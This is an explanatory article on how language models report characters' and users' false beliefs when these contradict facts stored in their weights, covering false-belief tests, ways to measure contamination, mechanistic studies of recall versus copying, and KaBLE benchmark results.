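# Attributing to characters beliefs that contradict a language model's stored factual knowledge

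## What it means to attribute a belief that contradicts a stored fact

Attributing a belief means saying what someone believes, or acting on it, whether or not the belief is true. It is part of what psychologists call theory of mind, the ability to track what other people think, want and know. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, must attribute beliefs when they summarise a novel, speak as a character in a game, or help a teacher find where a pupil went wrong. Often the belief is false, and the model learned the truth during training.

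A language model learns facts as it trains to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of writing. When asked where the Eiffel Tower is, it answers "Paris", though the question doesn't contain the answer. The answer comes from the model's weights (also called parameters), the billions of numbers that training adjusts. The facts a model can produce without being given them in the prompt are its parametric knowledge. A knowledge conflict arises when text in the prompt contradicts one of these facts.

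Now suppose the prompt contains a single sentence: "Anna believes the Eiffel Tower is in Rome." Three questions might follow it.

1. Where does Anna think the Eiffel Tower is?
2. Where is the Eiffel Tower?
3. Which country would Anna fly to in order to see it?

The answers are Rome, Paris and Italy, and people find them easy. The task is more complicated for a model because the word "Paris" isn't in the prompt. The model has to use the tower's stored location to answer the question about the tower, but keep it out of both answers about Anna. It can set aside only that fact, not everything it learned in training, because answering "Italy" requires knowing that Rome is in Italy, which isn't in the prompt either.

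### The false-belief test

Wimmer and Perner introduced the standard test of belief attribution in 1983 to find out at what age children understand that other people can be wrong (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026, *Understanding Large Language Models*). In the best-known version, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. The child is then asked where Sally will look for it. A child who answers "the basket" has kept Sally's belief separate from what the child saw. Children generally start to manage this between the ages of four and six.

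Sally's story differs from Anna's in where the truth comes from. Sally's story contains everything needed to answer questions about her, including the marble's real location. A model has no stored fact about the marble and can in principle answer correctly by carefully tracking the details in the prompt. In Anna's story, the competing answer comes from training, where the Eiffel Tower and Paris appeared together many times.

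Small open models do moderately well on the classic false-belief test, and large commercial ones do very well. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (Trott, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) tested 41 open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) on 192 short passages. Fourteen gave answers that depended reliably on whether the character had seen the object move, and the best model reached 74.5% accuracy, compared with 82.7% for people. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) tested GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek R1 and Grok 3 mini on Sally-Anne stories, and all four got full marks on the question of what Sally thinks.

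A perfect score on such a famous test is hard to interpret because, as de Haan and colleagues point out, models may be matching a familiar pattern. Scores vary more on less familiar material. In *From Belief Inference to Task Action*, Yin, Guo and colleagues (2026) had models follow events in a simulated household and report where each person believed each object was. Of the 247 cases in which the person's belief was out of date, Gemini 3.1 Pro got 233 right, GPT-6.1 Sol 218 and Claude Opus 5.5 158. Much of the difficulty was in working out who had seen what. When the experimenters listed the relevant evidence for each person, Claude's score rose to 204 and Gemini got all 247 right. In *Beyond Belief Nesting*, You, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a similar spread with stories built to rule out shortcuts. GPT-6 Sol answered 92.0% of the simplest belief questions correctly and Claude Opus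 5.5 answered 69.5%.

A model can also seem to attribute a belief to a character without doing so. *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (2026) examined what the open model OLMo 2 13B, the strongest in Trott and colleagues' sample, predicts about the character who moved the object and so can't be wrong about where it is. The model leaned further towards the object's old location when another character in the passage held a false belief. A model like that can do well on questions about Sally because someone in the story is mistaken, without attributing the mistake to Sally in particular.

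### Where the truth can be

Sally and Anna are two of four cases that tests of false belief tend to mix.

| Case | Example | Source of the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Story fact | Sally thinks the marble is in the basket; Anne has moved it to the box | The prompt only |
| Stored fact | Anna believes the Eiffel Tower is in Rome | The weights only |
| Stored and restated fact | "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris. Anna believes it is in Rome." | The prompt and the weights |
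| Out-of-date fact | A user believes Geoffrey Hinton won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics; the model's training data ends in 2023 | Neither |

Anna's case is the central one here because the truth is only in the model's weights. If the model answers "Paris" when asked what Anna thinks, the word can only have come from training. If the prompt also states the truth, the model may have recalled "Paris" or copied it from the prompt, and we can't tell which from the answer. An error about Sally's marble shows only that the model confused two parts of a story, because it has no stored fact about where the marble is.

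The Hinton example differs from Anna's because the user's belief is true and the model's stored information is out of date. *Moving boundaries* (2024), an appreciation of John Hopfield, relates that Hinton and Hopfield shared the prize on October 8, 2024, for work on machine learning with artificial neural networks. But a model whose training data ends in 2023 has stored Hinton as a computer scientist without a Nobel, and a physics prize for neural networks would have seemed an odd guess at the time. The model therefore treats the user's belief as a mistake. It could still attribute the belief correctly ("yes, you believe Hinton won"), but the example isn't evidence about how true stored facts interfere with attributing false beliefs.

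### Kinds of belief, and the verbs that report them

Anna's belief about the tower's city is an asserted belief because the text states it outright, and answering the first question takes little more than finding "Rome" in the sentence. The conclusion that she would fly to Italy follows from a derived belief, which a reader has to infer from what the character saw, was told or already believes. Sally's belief about the marble is also derived, since the narrator never mentions what Sally thinks. The distinction matters when comparing results because a model might report Anna's stated belief correctly but, when it has to reason a step further, use the tower's real location and answer that she would fly to France.

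It also matters who holds the belief. The belief can be third-person, as in "James believes that p", or first-person, as in "I believe that p", where the believer is the user the model is supposed to help. Correcting a user's factual mistake is often helpful, but the model can end up doing that instead of answering the user's question. Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, study this with items from the KaBLE benchmark of the form "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?", where the answer is yes whether or not X is true.

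"Anna knows the Eiffel Tower is in Rome" cannot be true, because nobody can know something false; linguists call "know" a factive verb for this reason. "Anna believes the Eiffel Tower is in Rome" may well be true, since it is a claim about Anna and not about where the tower is. A test question about what Anna knows is therefore partly about the world, and a model that rejects "Anna knows the Eiffel Tower is in Rome" has made no error.

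*Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought* (2026) illustrates the contrast with memo, a small programming language for modelling how one person reasons about another. Suppose a box labelled as candy contains a pencil. In memo, "knows" gives the friend in the model direct access to the observer's own record of the contents. "Thinks" builds a separate record for the friend, which can hold candy while the observer's holds a pencil. The paper also describes a cut-down version of the language without "thinks". The best prediction anyone can write in it is that the friend will guess pencil, which is also what three-year-olds tend to expect. Anna's belief about Rome likewise needs its own record. With only "knows" available, the closest prediction would be that she goes to Paris.

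"Thinks" and "believes" may do slightly more than leave open whether a claim is true. Some linguists hold that they suggest the claim is false, since a speaker who took it to be true could have said "knows". Consistent with this, Trott and colleagues found that both people and, on average, models favored the book's old location more when a passage ended with "John thinks the book is in the..." than when it ended with "John looks for the book in the...". The effect in people was almost exactly in the middle of the range for models. People were well ahead of every model in the main comparison, which was whether John had seen the book being moved. Trott and colleagues suggest that the association between "thinks" and falsehood is a habit of usage that a model can learn from word statistics alone, whereas tracking what John saw requires more.

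In Anna's example, the verb may account for some of a model's tendency to answer "Rome", so any comparison has to use the same verb throughout.

### Override, suppression and contamination

Before measuring anything, an experimenter has to establish that the model has stored the fact. The experimenter asks "Where is the Eiffel Tower?" without a story, preferably in more than one wording, and drops the item if the answer is wrong. A model that can't place the tower has no stored fact that could interfere, so for that model the item is equivalent to one about an invented landmark. The same check removes the Hinton item for any model trained too early to have learned that fact. Models that have learned fewer facts are therefore tested on fewer items, about more famous facts, so their scores are not strictly comparable with those of models that have learned more.

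For the items that remain, the stored fact can relate to the answer about Anna in three ways.

Contamination means that the stored fact changes the answer, or makes the right answer less probable. The obvious sign is a model answering "Paris" for Anna, but waiting for outright errors misses a good deal. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and "Rome" can lose ground to "Paris" while remaining the favourite. To see the loss one needs to know how probable "Rome" would have been without any stored fact. The imaginary-entity control supplies that figure. It is the same item rewritten about something invented, a device that *LLMs' Reading Comprehension Is Affected by Parametric Knowledge* (2024) uses in reading tests. "Anna believes the Velden Tower is in Rome" will do. Contamination is then a difference:

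contamination = P(believed answer | imaginary entity) − P(believed answer | known entity)

For example, if a model gave "Rome" a probability of 0.96 when Anna's belief is about the Velden Tower and 0.84 when it is about the Eiffel Tower, contamination would be 0.96 − 0.84 = 0.12. An ordinary accuracy score would miss this difference because "Rome" is the most probable answer in both cases. If most of the lost 0.12 went to "Paris", the stored fact is the likely cause, but if it is spread over unrelated words, the cause is probably something else about the item. Companies that sell access to closed models often don't reveal these probabilities, so an experimenter has to ask each question many times and compare how often the model answers "Rome".

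There is some reason to expect a positive number. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) found that statements in the prompt can sway a model less when they are about real entities than when they are about fake ones, though it didn't test statements attributed to characters.

Override means that the answer follows Anna's belief and the stored fact has no measurable effect on it. In the formula, "Rome" scores highest and contamination is indistinguishable from zero over a reasonably large number of items. A small effect could still go undetected, since twenty items, for example, are too few to rule out a contamination of 0.02.

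Suppression would mean that the model's recall of "Paris" weakens while it is answering about Anna. An experimenter can get a first indication by asking where the tower really is, with and without Anna's sentence in the prompt, and checking whether the sentence makes "Paris" less probable. But this measures recall during a different question. Measuring suppression while the model answers about Anna requires estimating from its internal activity how strongly "Paris" is present, then comparing that reading with a fair baseline. The plain question "Where is the Eiffel Tower?" is a poor baseline because it asks for the location directly, so the reading for almost any other prompt would look weak in comparison. A sentence in which Anna owns a poster of the tower would be fairer. The amount of suppression is the reading for the poster sentence minus the reading for the belief sentence, and it must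 be above zero to support the claim.

Suppression can occur with either of the other outcomes. Contamination can be zero whether the model recalled "Paris" at full strength but did not use it, or barely recalled it. Only the internal reading can distinguish these cases.

A close precedent for measuring contamination as a difference is a study by Nutchanon Yongsatianchot in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence*, edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026). Alice leaves her violin in a blue container and goes outside, and her sister moves it. The reader is told either which container the violin is now in or only that it is in a different one. Alice's belief is the same in both versions, and only the reader's knowledge differs. When human adults know the true location, their estimate of the probability that Alice will look there rises by 11 percentage points,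 a bias known as the curse of knowledge. GPT-5 gave a probability of about 100% for the blue container and 0% for the true location in both versions.

The older GPT-4o gave the blue container 43% without information about where the violin was and about 77% with it, a difference of minus 34 points. The missing information made the question harder because GPT-4o often responded by working out where the violin could be, without considering Alice. Similarly, a model with no information about the imaginary Velden Tower might hedge or say that no such tower exists. That would lower the probability of "Rome" in the control as well, making contamination look smaller than it is.

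*The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (Zhang, 2026) avoids this by replacing the hidden fact with a different one, whereas the imaginary-entity control removes it. Each of the paper's 480 scenes contains a secret the character can't perceive, such as a remark in a language the character doesn't speak, and each has a twin in which only the secret differs. The score is the share of replies that mention the scene's own secret minus the share that mention the twin's, so that lucky guesses cancel out. This is a neater control than an invented tower, but it depends on the secrets being in the prompt, where an experimenter can rewrite them. The Eiffel Tower's location is stored in the model, so making a twin for Anna's case would take a second copy of the model, identical except for having learned that the tower is in, say, Madrid.

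## How a stored fact competes with a statement in the prompt

A model uses separate mechanisms to recall "Paris" from its weights and to copy "Rome" from Anna's sentence. Researchers have mostly studied the competition between the two with prompts that make a false statement, such as "The capital of Poland is London," and mention no character.

### Recalling a fact

A transformer, the type of network behind almost all current language models, splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it keeps a long list of numbers, the residual stream, which works as a running total. Every layer of the network adds to it:

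new residual stream = old residual stream + attention output + MLP output

The attention output comes from attention heads, each of which gives every earlier token a weight and brings information from the heavily weighted ones to the current token. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on one token at a time. After the last layer, the model turns the final token's residual stream into a score, called a logit, for every possible next token, then converts the logits into probabilities. Because the residual stream is a sum, researchers can estimate how much each head or MLP added to the logit of "Paris".

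*Summing Up The Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2023) used this property to analyze simple fact recall, mainly in the open model Pythia-2.8B. For a prompt like "The Eiffel Tower is in the country of", recall works roughly as follows.

1. Early MLPs add facts about the tower to the residual stream at the last token of its name. A token can draw only on the tokens before it, so this happens before the word "country" has had any influence. The facts may include Paris and iron as well as France.
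2. In later layers, some attention heads carry facts about the tower to the final token, "of".
3. Other heads respond to "country" and raise the logits of many countries, such as China and Sudan.
4. The contributions add up. France gains from both sources, so it usually finishes ahead of Paris and China.

The heads in step 2 often retrieve facts that the prompt doesn't require. On the prompt "Michael Jordan is from the country of", Chughtai and colleagues found that a head still raised the logit of "basketball". Mentioning the Eiffel Tower may therefore be enough to raise the logit of "Paris". The study didn't test sentences about beliefs, though. In Anna's sentence, "Anna believes" comes before the tower's name, so those words could change what the early MLPs add.

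### Copying from the prompt

The simplest kind of copying depends on repetition. If a prompt contains "the tower is in Rome" and later repeats "the tower is in", attention heads called induction heads attend to "Rome", because it followed the same words earlier, and raise its logit.

A word can also become more likely without any repeated phrase. Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Llama See, Llama Do*, found that models give a higher logit to any word that has already appeared in the prompt, even a random one. Putting the single word "Promotion" before a question about the colour of mangoes makes "Promotion" a more likely answer. The effect can multiply a word's probability by 10 to 100, but the absolute increase is usually small. A word that starts at one in 100,000 reaches one in 1,000 at most. False statements raised the logits of their words more than true statements did. So "Rome"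 should become slightly more likely just by appearing in the prompt, no matter who holds the belief.

An example with invented numbers shows how the two routes combine. The prompt is "Anna believes the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. Anna thinks the tower is in the city of", and we consider only two possible next words.

| Contribution to the logit | "Rome" | "Paris" |
|---|---|---|
| Heads that respond to "city" | 2 | 2 |
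| Recall of the tower's location | 0 | 4 |
| Copying from the prompt | 7 | 0 |
| Total | 9 | 6 |

The ratio of the two probabilities is e raised to the difference between the totals. A difference of 3 makes the ratio about 20 to 1, which gives "Rome" 95%. The imaginary Velden Tower has no location to recall, so "Paris" has a total of only 2, the difference is 7, and "Rome" gets 99.9%. Contamination is then about 0.05. The model answers correctly in both cases, and recall of "Paris" is at full strength throughout.

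### Tracing the two answers

In *Competition of Mechanisms*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) tested whether GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 117 million parameters, would recall a stored fact or copy a false statement from the prompt. They checked the results in the larger Pythia-6.9B. For each model, they used 10,000 prompts of the form "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The next word could be "Apple", recalled from the model's weights, or "Google", copied from the prompt. GPT-2 favoured the false answer 96% of the time.

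Applying the model's final step, the conversion into logits, to the residual stream at earlier layers and at other tokens can show where each answer came from. In GPT-2's early layers, the true answer was strongest at the subject of the sentence (the iPhone), and the false one was strongest where the prompt states it. At the final token, the logits of both answers then rose from layer to layer, and the false answer began to pull ahead after the fifth of the twelve layers. The true answer's logit kept rising even as it fell behind, which suggests that the false statement hadn't stopped the model from recalling the fact. This is weak evidence, because the logits of other company names may well rise in the same way.

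They then calculated a score for each attention head:

Δ = logit added to the false answer − logit added to the true answer

A few heads had large positive scores, meaning that they favoured copying. Two heads in the last two layers made up about 70% of all the negative contributions. These two heads mostly attended to "Google" and lowered its logit, rather than fetching "Apple" from the iPhone token. When GPT-2 gave the true answer, it was mainly because copying was weaker rather than because recall was stronger.

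When Ortu and colleagues disabled these two heads, the share of true answers fell from 4.13% to 0.65%. When they multiplied the heads' weight on the false word by five, the share rose to about 50%. Adjusting three heads in Pythia-6.9B raised its share of true answers from 30% to about 50%.

All of this weakens the copied word. Suppression in Anna's case would mean weakening the stored fact, and these heads show no sign of doing that. They could still matter for Anna, because the copied word is the right answer to a question about what she thinks. Suppose that heads like these lower the logit of "Rome" in the table above by 1. Its lead over "Paris" shrinks to 2, and its probability drops to 88%. In the Velden Tower version, the probability of "Rome" stays at 99.8%. Contamination therefore grows from 0.05 to 0.12, although recall is exactly as strong as before.

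### What later work changed

Two groups in Amsterdam repeated these experiments in 2025 and confirmed the main results for GPT-2 and Pythia, but both found that the effect depends less on truth than it first seemed.

Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, tested whether the heads lower the probability of false words in particular or of copied words in general. They replaced the false word in each prompt with the true one, so that the prompt stated that Apple developed the iPhone and then repeated the sentence for the model to complete. If the heads acted only against false words, strengthening them should not reduce accuracy on these prompts. But with the heads strengthened tenfold, GPT-2 gave the true answer less than 70% of the time. The heads oppose copying whether or not the copied word is true, so if they lower the probability of "Rome" after a sentence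 about Anna, that doesn't show that the model has registered her belief as false.

Another weakness of the prompts was that, in 62% of those for GPT-2, the true answer was part of the subject's name. *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues, 2025) gives examples such as the Honda Aviator and Microsoft Office 2007. When Campregher and colleagues strengthened the two heads tenfold, the model gave the true answer 71% of the time on these prompts and 23% on the rest. Much of what looked like recall in GPT-2 was copying from the name. The same problem can affect a belief test. If the prompt says "Anna believes that Google makes the Honda Aviator", a model that answers "Honda" may have copied it from the name instead of recalling it.

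The form of the question also matters. The original prompts end by repeating the false sentence up to its last word, which is ideal for induction heads. When Dotsinski and colleagues instead asked "What company developed iPhone?", GPT-2's share of true answers rose from 5% to 50%, on a somewhat different selection of items. By the same logic, "Anna believes the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. Anna believes the Eiffel Tower is in" is a very easy test, because a model could pass it by repeating a string of words, without using the fact that the belief is Anna's.

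Dotsinski and colleagues found that recall and copying still compete in the newer Llama 3.1 8B, but they found no small group of heads that controlled the outcome. Disabling the head that most promoted copying, or strengthening the two that most suppressed it, raised the share of true answers from 15% to only 22%. Either more heads influence the outcome in the newer model, or the method misses some of the important ones.

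A much broader comparison suggests that models have no fixed preference between the prompt and stored facts. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) gave 31 open models of up to 32 billion parameters prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:". Larger models tended to give the stored answer more often, with a correlation of 0.53 between size and the share of stored answers. But the training that turns a raw model into an assistant had no consistent effect. It lowered the share of stored answers by 13 percentage points on average in the Qwen3 family and raised it by 21 points in the Instruct versions of Ministral-3.

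Wording made the largest difference. Qwen3-14B never preferred the stored capital in the question format above, but it did so 95% of the time when the same false statement was followed by "Of course, the capital of Poland is". Text between the statement and the question also mattered, which is relevant to stories, where a character's belief may appear pages before a question about it. A paragraph of unrelated biology raised Pythia-2.8B's preference for the false capital from 29% to 93%, but the same kind of paragraph lowered it by 39 points in the smallest Ministral-3 base model. A result from one template and model therefore predicts little about another, and the same caution should apply to belief questions.

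One variation tests whether a model responds to what a statement asserts or only to the words in it. Fouilhé and colleagues changed the statement to "The capital of Poland is not London." Pythia-160M, the smallest Pythia model they tested, preferred the named city to the real capital in 97% of cases, compared with 96% without the "not". For Pythia-12B, adding "not" lowered the figure from 51% to 9%. The smallest model responded to the named city and hardly at all to the negation. If it answered "Rome" to a question about Anna, that answer would not be evidence of belief attribution.

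### Claims that the prompt reports without endorsing

Belief reports, like rumours, introduce a claim without asserting that it is true. Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026), in *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, compared "The grass is definitely purple" with "There is an unverified rumor that the grass is purple" and then asked what colour the grass is. Qwen2.5-7B favoured the colour in the prompt about 90% of the time after the first kind of sentence and still did so 14% of the time after the second.

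They also looked for the part of the internal state that causes this difference. Using true statements, where the prompt and the stored fact agree, they compared the residual stream after confident and doubtful versions. They took the average difference as a direction for how strongly a prompt supports its claim. For false statements, they then swapped the values along this direction between the confident and doubtful versions of the same prompt, at eight layers in turn. The swap reproduced 68% of the original difference in behaviour in Qwen2.5-7B, 56% in Llama 3.1 8B and 30% in OLMo 2 7B, while swaps along random directions had almost no effect. So these models represent how strongly the prompt supports a claim, and this representation affects their answers.

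The result is narrow. A direction found with colours closed only 9% of the gap on questions about what objects are made of, compared with 57% for a direction found with those objects. On facts about countries and US states, a direction from one task separated confident from doubtful prompts almost perfectly in the other. But swapping values along that direction at any single layer barely changed the answers, so an experimenter can read information from a model that the model does not use.

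A rumour also differs from a belief. "Unverified" warns the reader that the claim may be false, whereas "Anna believes" may not carry that warning. Shih and colleagues also asked only about the grass itself, not about what the rumour claims. Such wordings may not all have the same effect, since changing "I might be wrong" to "I am certain" in the prompt moved Qwen's choices by only about one percentage point.

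### Hypothetical statements

The reading test in *LLMs' Reading Comprehension Is Affected by Parametric Knowledge* covers more ways of mentioning something without asserting it. It uses 50 simple questions that ChatGPT could answer from memory, such as "What did Mary Wollstonecraft fight for?", and pairs each with three versions of a one-sentence text.

- **Supported:** Mary Wollstonecraft fought for women's rights.
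- **Contradicting:** Mary Wollstonecraft fought for immigrants' rights.
- **Imaginary:** The Zogloxians fought for women's rights. (The question then asks about the Zogloxians.)

The model has to answer from the text alone, or reply "None" if the text doesn't contain the answer. For the plain sentences above, the answer is always there. Five further constructions take it away:

- **negation:** the Zogloxians did not fight for women's rights
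- **doubt:** it is unlikely that they fought for women's rights
- **modal verb:** they might have fought for women's rights
- **if-clause:** if they had fought for women's rights, they might have made their society more equal
- **would-clause:** if they had lived in a progressive society, they would have fought for women's rights

None of these tells the reader what the Zogloxians fought for, so the right reply to the unchanged question is "None".

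The models, all from 2023, were GPT-4, LLaMA 2 70B, Mixtral 8x7B and two versions of GPT-3.5. F1 scores measured how many words each answer shared with the correct one. With plain sentences, every model scored close to perfect on the supported and imaginary sets, but scores on the contradicting set varied between models. With modal and conditional sentences, stored facts influenced every model's answers.

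| Model | Plain false statements | Modal and conditional sentences, compared with imaginary ones |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | F1 below 70% | Worse if the content is true, better if it is false |
| GPT-4 | Below 70% with one prompt, almost unaffected by stored facts with another | Worse if true, better if false |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Almost unaffected | Worse if true, better if false |
| LLaMA 2 70B | Almost unaffected | Worse if true, the same or worse if false |

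Some of the difficulty did not come from stored facts. Even on the imaginary set, about the Zogloxians, all the models did far worse with modal and conditional sentences than with plain ones, and modal verbs were especially hard. In nearly 95% of ChatGPT's errors on this set, it answered as if the "might" or "if" weren't there. Without an imaginary set, an experimenter could easily have blamed these errors on a conflict with stored knowledge.

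Comparing the sets isolates the part that comes from stored facts. If a text says that Wollstonecraft might have fought for women's rights, models were more likely to answer "women's rights" than they were for the Zogloxians, because the text agrees with the stored fact. If it says that she might have fought for immigrants' rights, most models were more likely to reply "None". This is correct, but the analysis of 2,880 responses suggests that they often gave this reply for the wrong reason. Texts that contradict a stored fact made models abstain whether or not abstaining was right. With plain false statements, where the answer was in the text, 93% of the errors on the contradicting set were abstentions and only 7% were real-world answers.

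LLaMA 2 gave the stored fact more often, which is why false content didn't improve its score. For example, when a text says "The Deutsche Mark may be the currency of Germany now", a model that makes this error answers "Euro", a word that isn't in the text. So the models that seemed to set stored facts aside for plain false statements did not do so for hypothetical ones, though only some of their errors were answers that gave the stored fact. Instructing the models to ignore their stored knowledge improved their scores, but the pattern remained.

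The test has no sentences with "believes" or "thinks". The grammatically closest construction is "it is unlikely that", which also puts the claim in a that-clause. GPT-3.5 treated those sentences much like negated ones and did well, while LLaMA 2 and Mixtral did considerably worse with them. A belief report also differs from every construction in the test because it lets the reader answer a new question. From "Anna believes that Wollstonecraft fought for immigrants' rights", we learn what Anna thinks, though still not what Wollstonecraft fought for.

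### Two opposite errors

The sentence about Anna makes a claim about her, not about the tower, so strictly there is no knowledge conflict. The experiments above still suggest that both answers will be active. The tower's name can bring up "Paris" whatever the sentence is about, and appearing in the prompt strengthens "Rome" even if nothing there presents it as true.

The model can therefore make two errors. It can answer with the truth when asked what Anna believes, which is contamination, or answer with Anna's belief when asked what is true. Asking both questions about each item shows which error occurred.

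| "Where does Anna think it is?" | "Where is it?" | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Rome | Paris | Nothing |
| Paris | Paris | The truth entered the answer about Anna |
| Rome | Rome | Anna's belief entered the answer about the world |

A model that always copied the city in the prompt would answer the first question correctly and the second incorrectly. The second error, like contamination, can be measured by taking the probability of "Rome" as the tower's real location with Anna's sentence in the prompt and subtracting its probability without the sentence.

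If the results for flat statements carry over, larger models should be more prone to the first error and smaller models to the second, though wording and later training will create many exceptions. Some failures will fit neither description. The reading test suggests that a model may decline to answer, or object that the tower isn't in Rome, more often than it answers "Paris" for Anna. If so, counting only "Paris" as contamination would underestimate the stored fact's effect.

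Making a model rely more on the prompt in general would reduce the first error but increase the second. It also wouldn't help the model answer which country Anna would fly to, because "Italy" depends on a stored fact about Rome. To get all three answers right, a model has to choose its source separately for each question. That would require something like a router, a part of its internal state that selects between the belief and reality.

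## Reporting a false belief that the text states outright

In the simplest test of belief attribution, a researcher tells the model that James believes the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, then asks whether James believes this. Language models in 2024 still got about one in five such questions wrong when the belief was false. When the researcher wrote "I believe" instead of "James believes", they got nearly half wrong.

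### The KaBLE benchmark

Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024) obtained these figures in *Belief in the Machine* with KaBLE (Knowledge and Belief Evaluation), a benchmark built from 1,000 sentences in ten fields. Half are facts that the team checked against sources such as Britannica and NASA, as Dolan (2025) reports in *Scientists just uncovered a major limitation in how AI models understand truth*. The other half are versions of such facts made false by changing a detail or two.

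Every sentence goes into 13 templates, which makes 13,000 questions. The list below shows the seven templates that matter most here, with p standing for the sentence. Each of the last two entries covers a pair of templates, one about James and one about Mary.

- **Fact check:** Is it true that p?
- **First-person belief:** I believe that p. Do I believe that p?
- **"Really":** I believe that p. Do I really believe that p?
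- **Third-person belief:** James believes that p. Does James believe that p?
- **Contrast:** the third-person item with an extra sentence in the middle, "Mary does not believe that p."

The other six are about whether p is true, given that someone asserts, knows or believes it, or about nested knowledge ("James knows that Mary knows that p").

The model chooses between "Yes", "No" and "Undeterminable". Only "Yes" is correct for the first-person, third-person and contrast questions, whether p is true or false. "Undeterminable" also counts as correct for the "really" question and for a fact check on a false sentence.

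### How models scored

The 2024 preprint covered 15 models. Their average scores were as follows.

| Question | p is true | p is false |
|---|---|---|
| Is it true that p? | 85.7% | 74.5% |
| I believe that p. Do I believe that p? | 92.1% | 54.4% |
| James believes that p. Does James believe that p? | about 95% | 80.7% |

Adding the sentence about Mary raised the average score on James's false beliefs to about 92%. Scores varied widely between models. GPT-4 confirmed only 22% of the user's false beliefs, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet confirmed more than 97% of those held by James or Mary.

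The version published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in November 2025 covered 24 models and split them into older and newer groups at the release of GPT-4o in May 2024. Nature Asia's press release, *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), gives these averages.

| | Before GPT-4o | GPT-4o and later |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in checking true sentences | 84.8% | 91.1% |
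| Accuracy in checking false sentences | 71.5% | 91.5% |
| Drop from true to false beliefs, first person | 38.6% | 34.3% |
| Drop from true to false beliefs, third person | 15.5% | 1.6% |

The newer models had almost stopped denying or questioning that James held a false belief, but they still did this with the user. According to Dolan, they confirmed 95% of false third-person beliefs and 62.6% of false first-person ones. GPT-4o confirmed 98.2% of the user's true beliefs and 64.4% of the false ones. DeepSeek R1, which reasons at length before it answers, confirmed over 90% of the true ones and 14.4% of the false ones.

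All 24 of these models date from 2025 or earlier. Nguyen and Salim have since asked ten open models the first-person question, including four from Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 family, released in 2026. On false beliefs, Qwen 3.5 27B scored 85% and Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B scored 33%. Nguyen and Salim didn't test closed models or ask the third-person question, so their results don't show whether the strongest systems of 2026 still have the problem.

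### A wrong answer about dragons

One of the false sentences is that the Chinese government lends dragons to zoos, presumably an edit of a true sentence about pandas. When the researchers told Claude 3.5 that they believed this and then asked it whether they did, Claude answered that dragons are mythical, that nothing shows they exist, and that "clearly you don't believe this because it's incorrect" (Euronews, 2025).

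The answer makes three steps.

1. Dragons don't exist.
2. So the Chinese government doesn't lend them to zoos.
3. So the user doesn't believe that it does.

The third step follows from the second only if people never believe anything false. The step would be sound for "know", so Claude treated "believe" as though it were factive too. A more charitable reading is that hardly anyone believes in zoo dragons and the user is probably joking, but the reason Claude gave was that the claim is incorrect. Models also fail on false beliefs that many people do hold, such as Suzgun and colleagues' example of a user who believes that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis.

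Other wrong answers don't address the user's belief at all. Nguyen and Salim quote a reply from the open model Gemma 3 12B about a user who supposes that Pope Urban III called the First Crusade to free the Holy Land from Buddhist rule. The reply began with a statement that the question was whether this claim is true. It then noted that the pope was Urban II and that the Holy Land was under Muslim rule, and answered "No". Those corrections are accurate, but the question was about what the user believes.

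### Fact-checking in place of attribution

Josep Curto of the Open University of Catalonia, one of the outside experts in Science Media Centre Spain's *The language models used by tools such as ChatGPT fail to identify*, reads the results as models giving their stored factual knowledge priority over the user's belief. Taken literally, this predicts that models will have as much trouble with James's belief as with the user's, because p is the same sentence in both cases and the model has the same stored fact about it. But the newer models' scores for the two differ by 32 points. Curto's reading also doesn't explain why adding a sentence about Mary helps, since that sentence doesn't change the stored fact.

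Nguyen and Salim propose that when models are asked whether the user believes p, they answer whether p is true. A model that always did this would do well on true beliefs, because "Yes" is the right answer to both questions. Its score on false beliefs would be the share of false sentences that it wrongly classifies as true.

A rough calculation shows how often models would have to do this to produce the published scores:

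score on false beliefs = (1 − f) × a + f × e

Here f is the share of questions that the model treats as fact checks, a is its score when it answers the question asked, and e is the share of false sentences it takes to be true. For the newer models, the third-person score of 95% is a reasonable guess at a, and e is 100 − 91.5, or 8.5%. A score of 62.6% then implies that f is about 37%. If the same a and e hold for DeepSeek R1, its score of 14.4% implies that f is about 93%, which suggests that it was checking facts nearly all the time.

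For more direct evidence, Nguyen and Salim looked at written reasoning. They had another model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, sort 9,000 chains of reasoning by main strategy, and its labels matched the researchers' on 82.5% of a hand-labelled sample. It labelled about 43% of the chains as checking whether the claim was true. When the claim was false, those chains led to the right answer 25.1% of the time, compared with 75.8% for the rest. This correlation doesn't show that fact-checking caused the errors, since some prompts might both encourage fact-checking and be harder for another reason.

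They therefore varied the instructions. Each version reminded the model that the question was about the user's stated belief, and added that it must, may or should not check facts. The scores on false claims, averaged over "believe", "think", "suppose" and "am certain", were:

| Instruction | Score on false claims |
|---|---|
| None | 48.3% |
| Must check facts | 37.2% |
| May check facts | 56.8% |
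| Should not check facts | 80.7% |

The reminder about the user's belief can't explain the improvement by itself, because accuracy fell when the same reminder came with an instruction to check facts. So fact-checking causes many of the errors, and most of these models can report the belief when the prompt steers them away from fact-checking.

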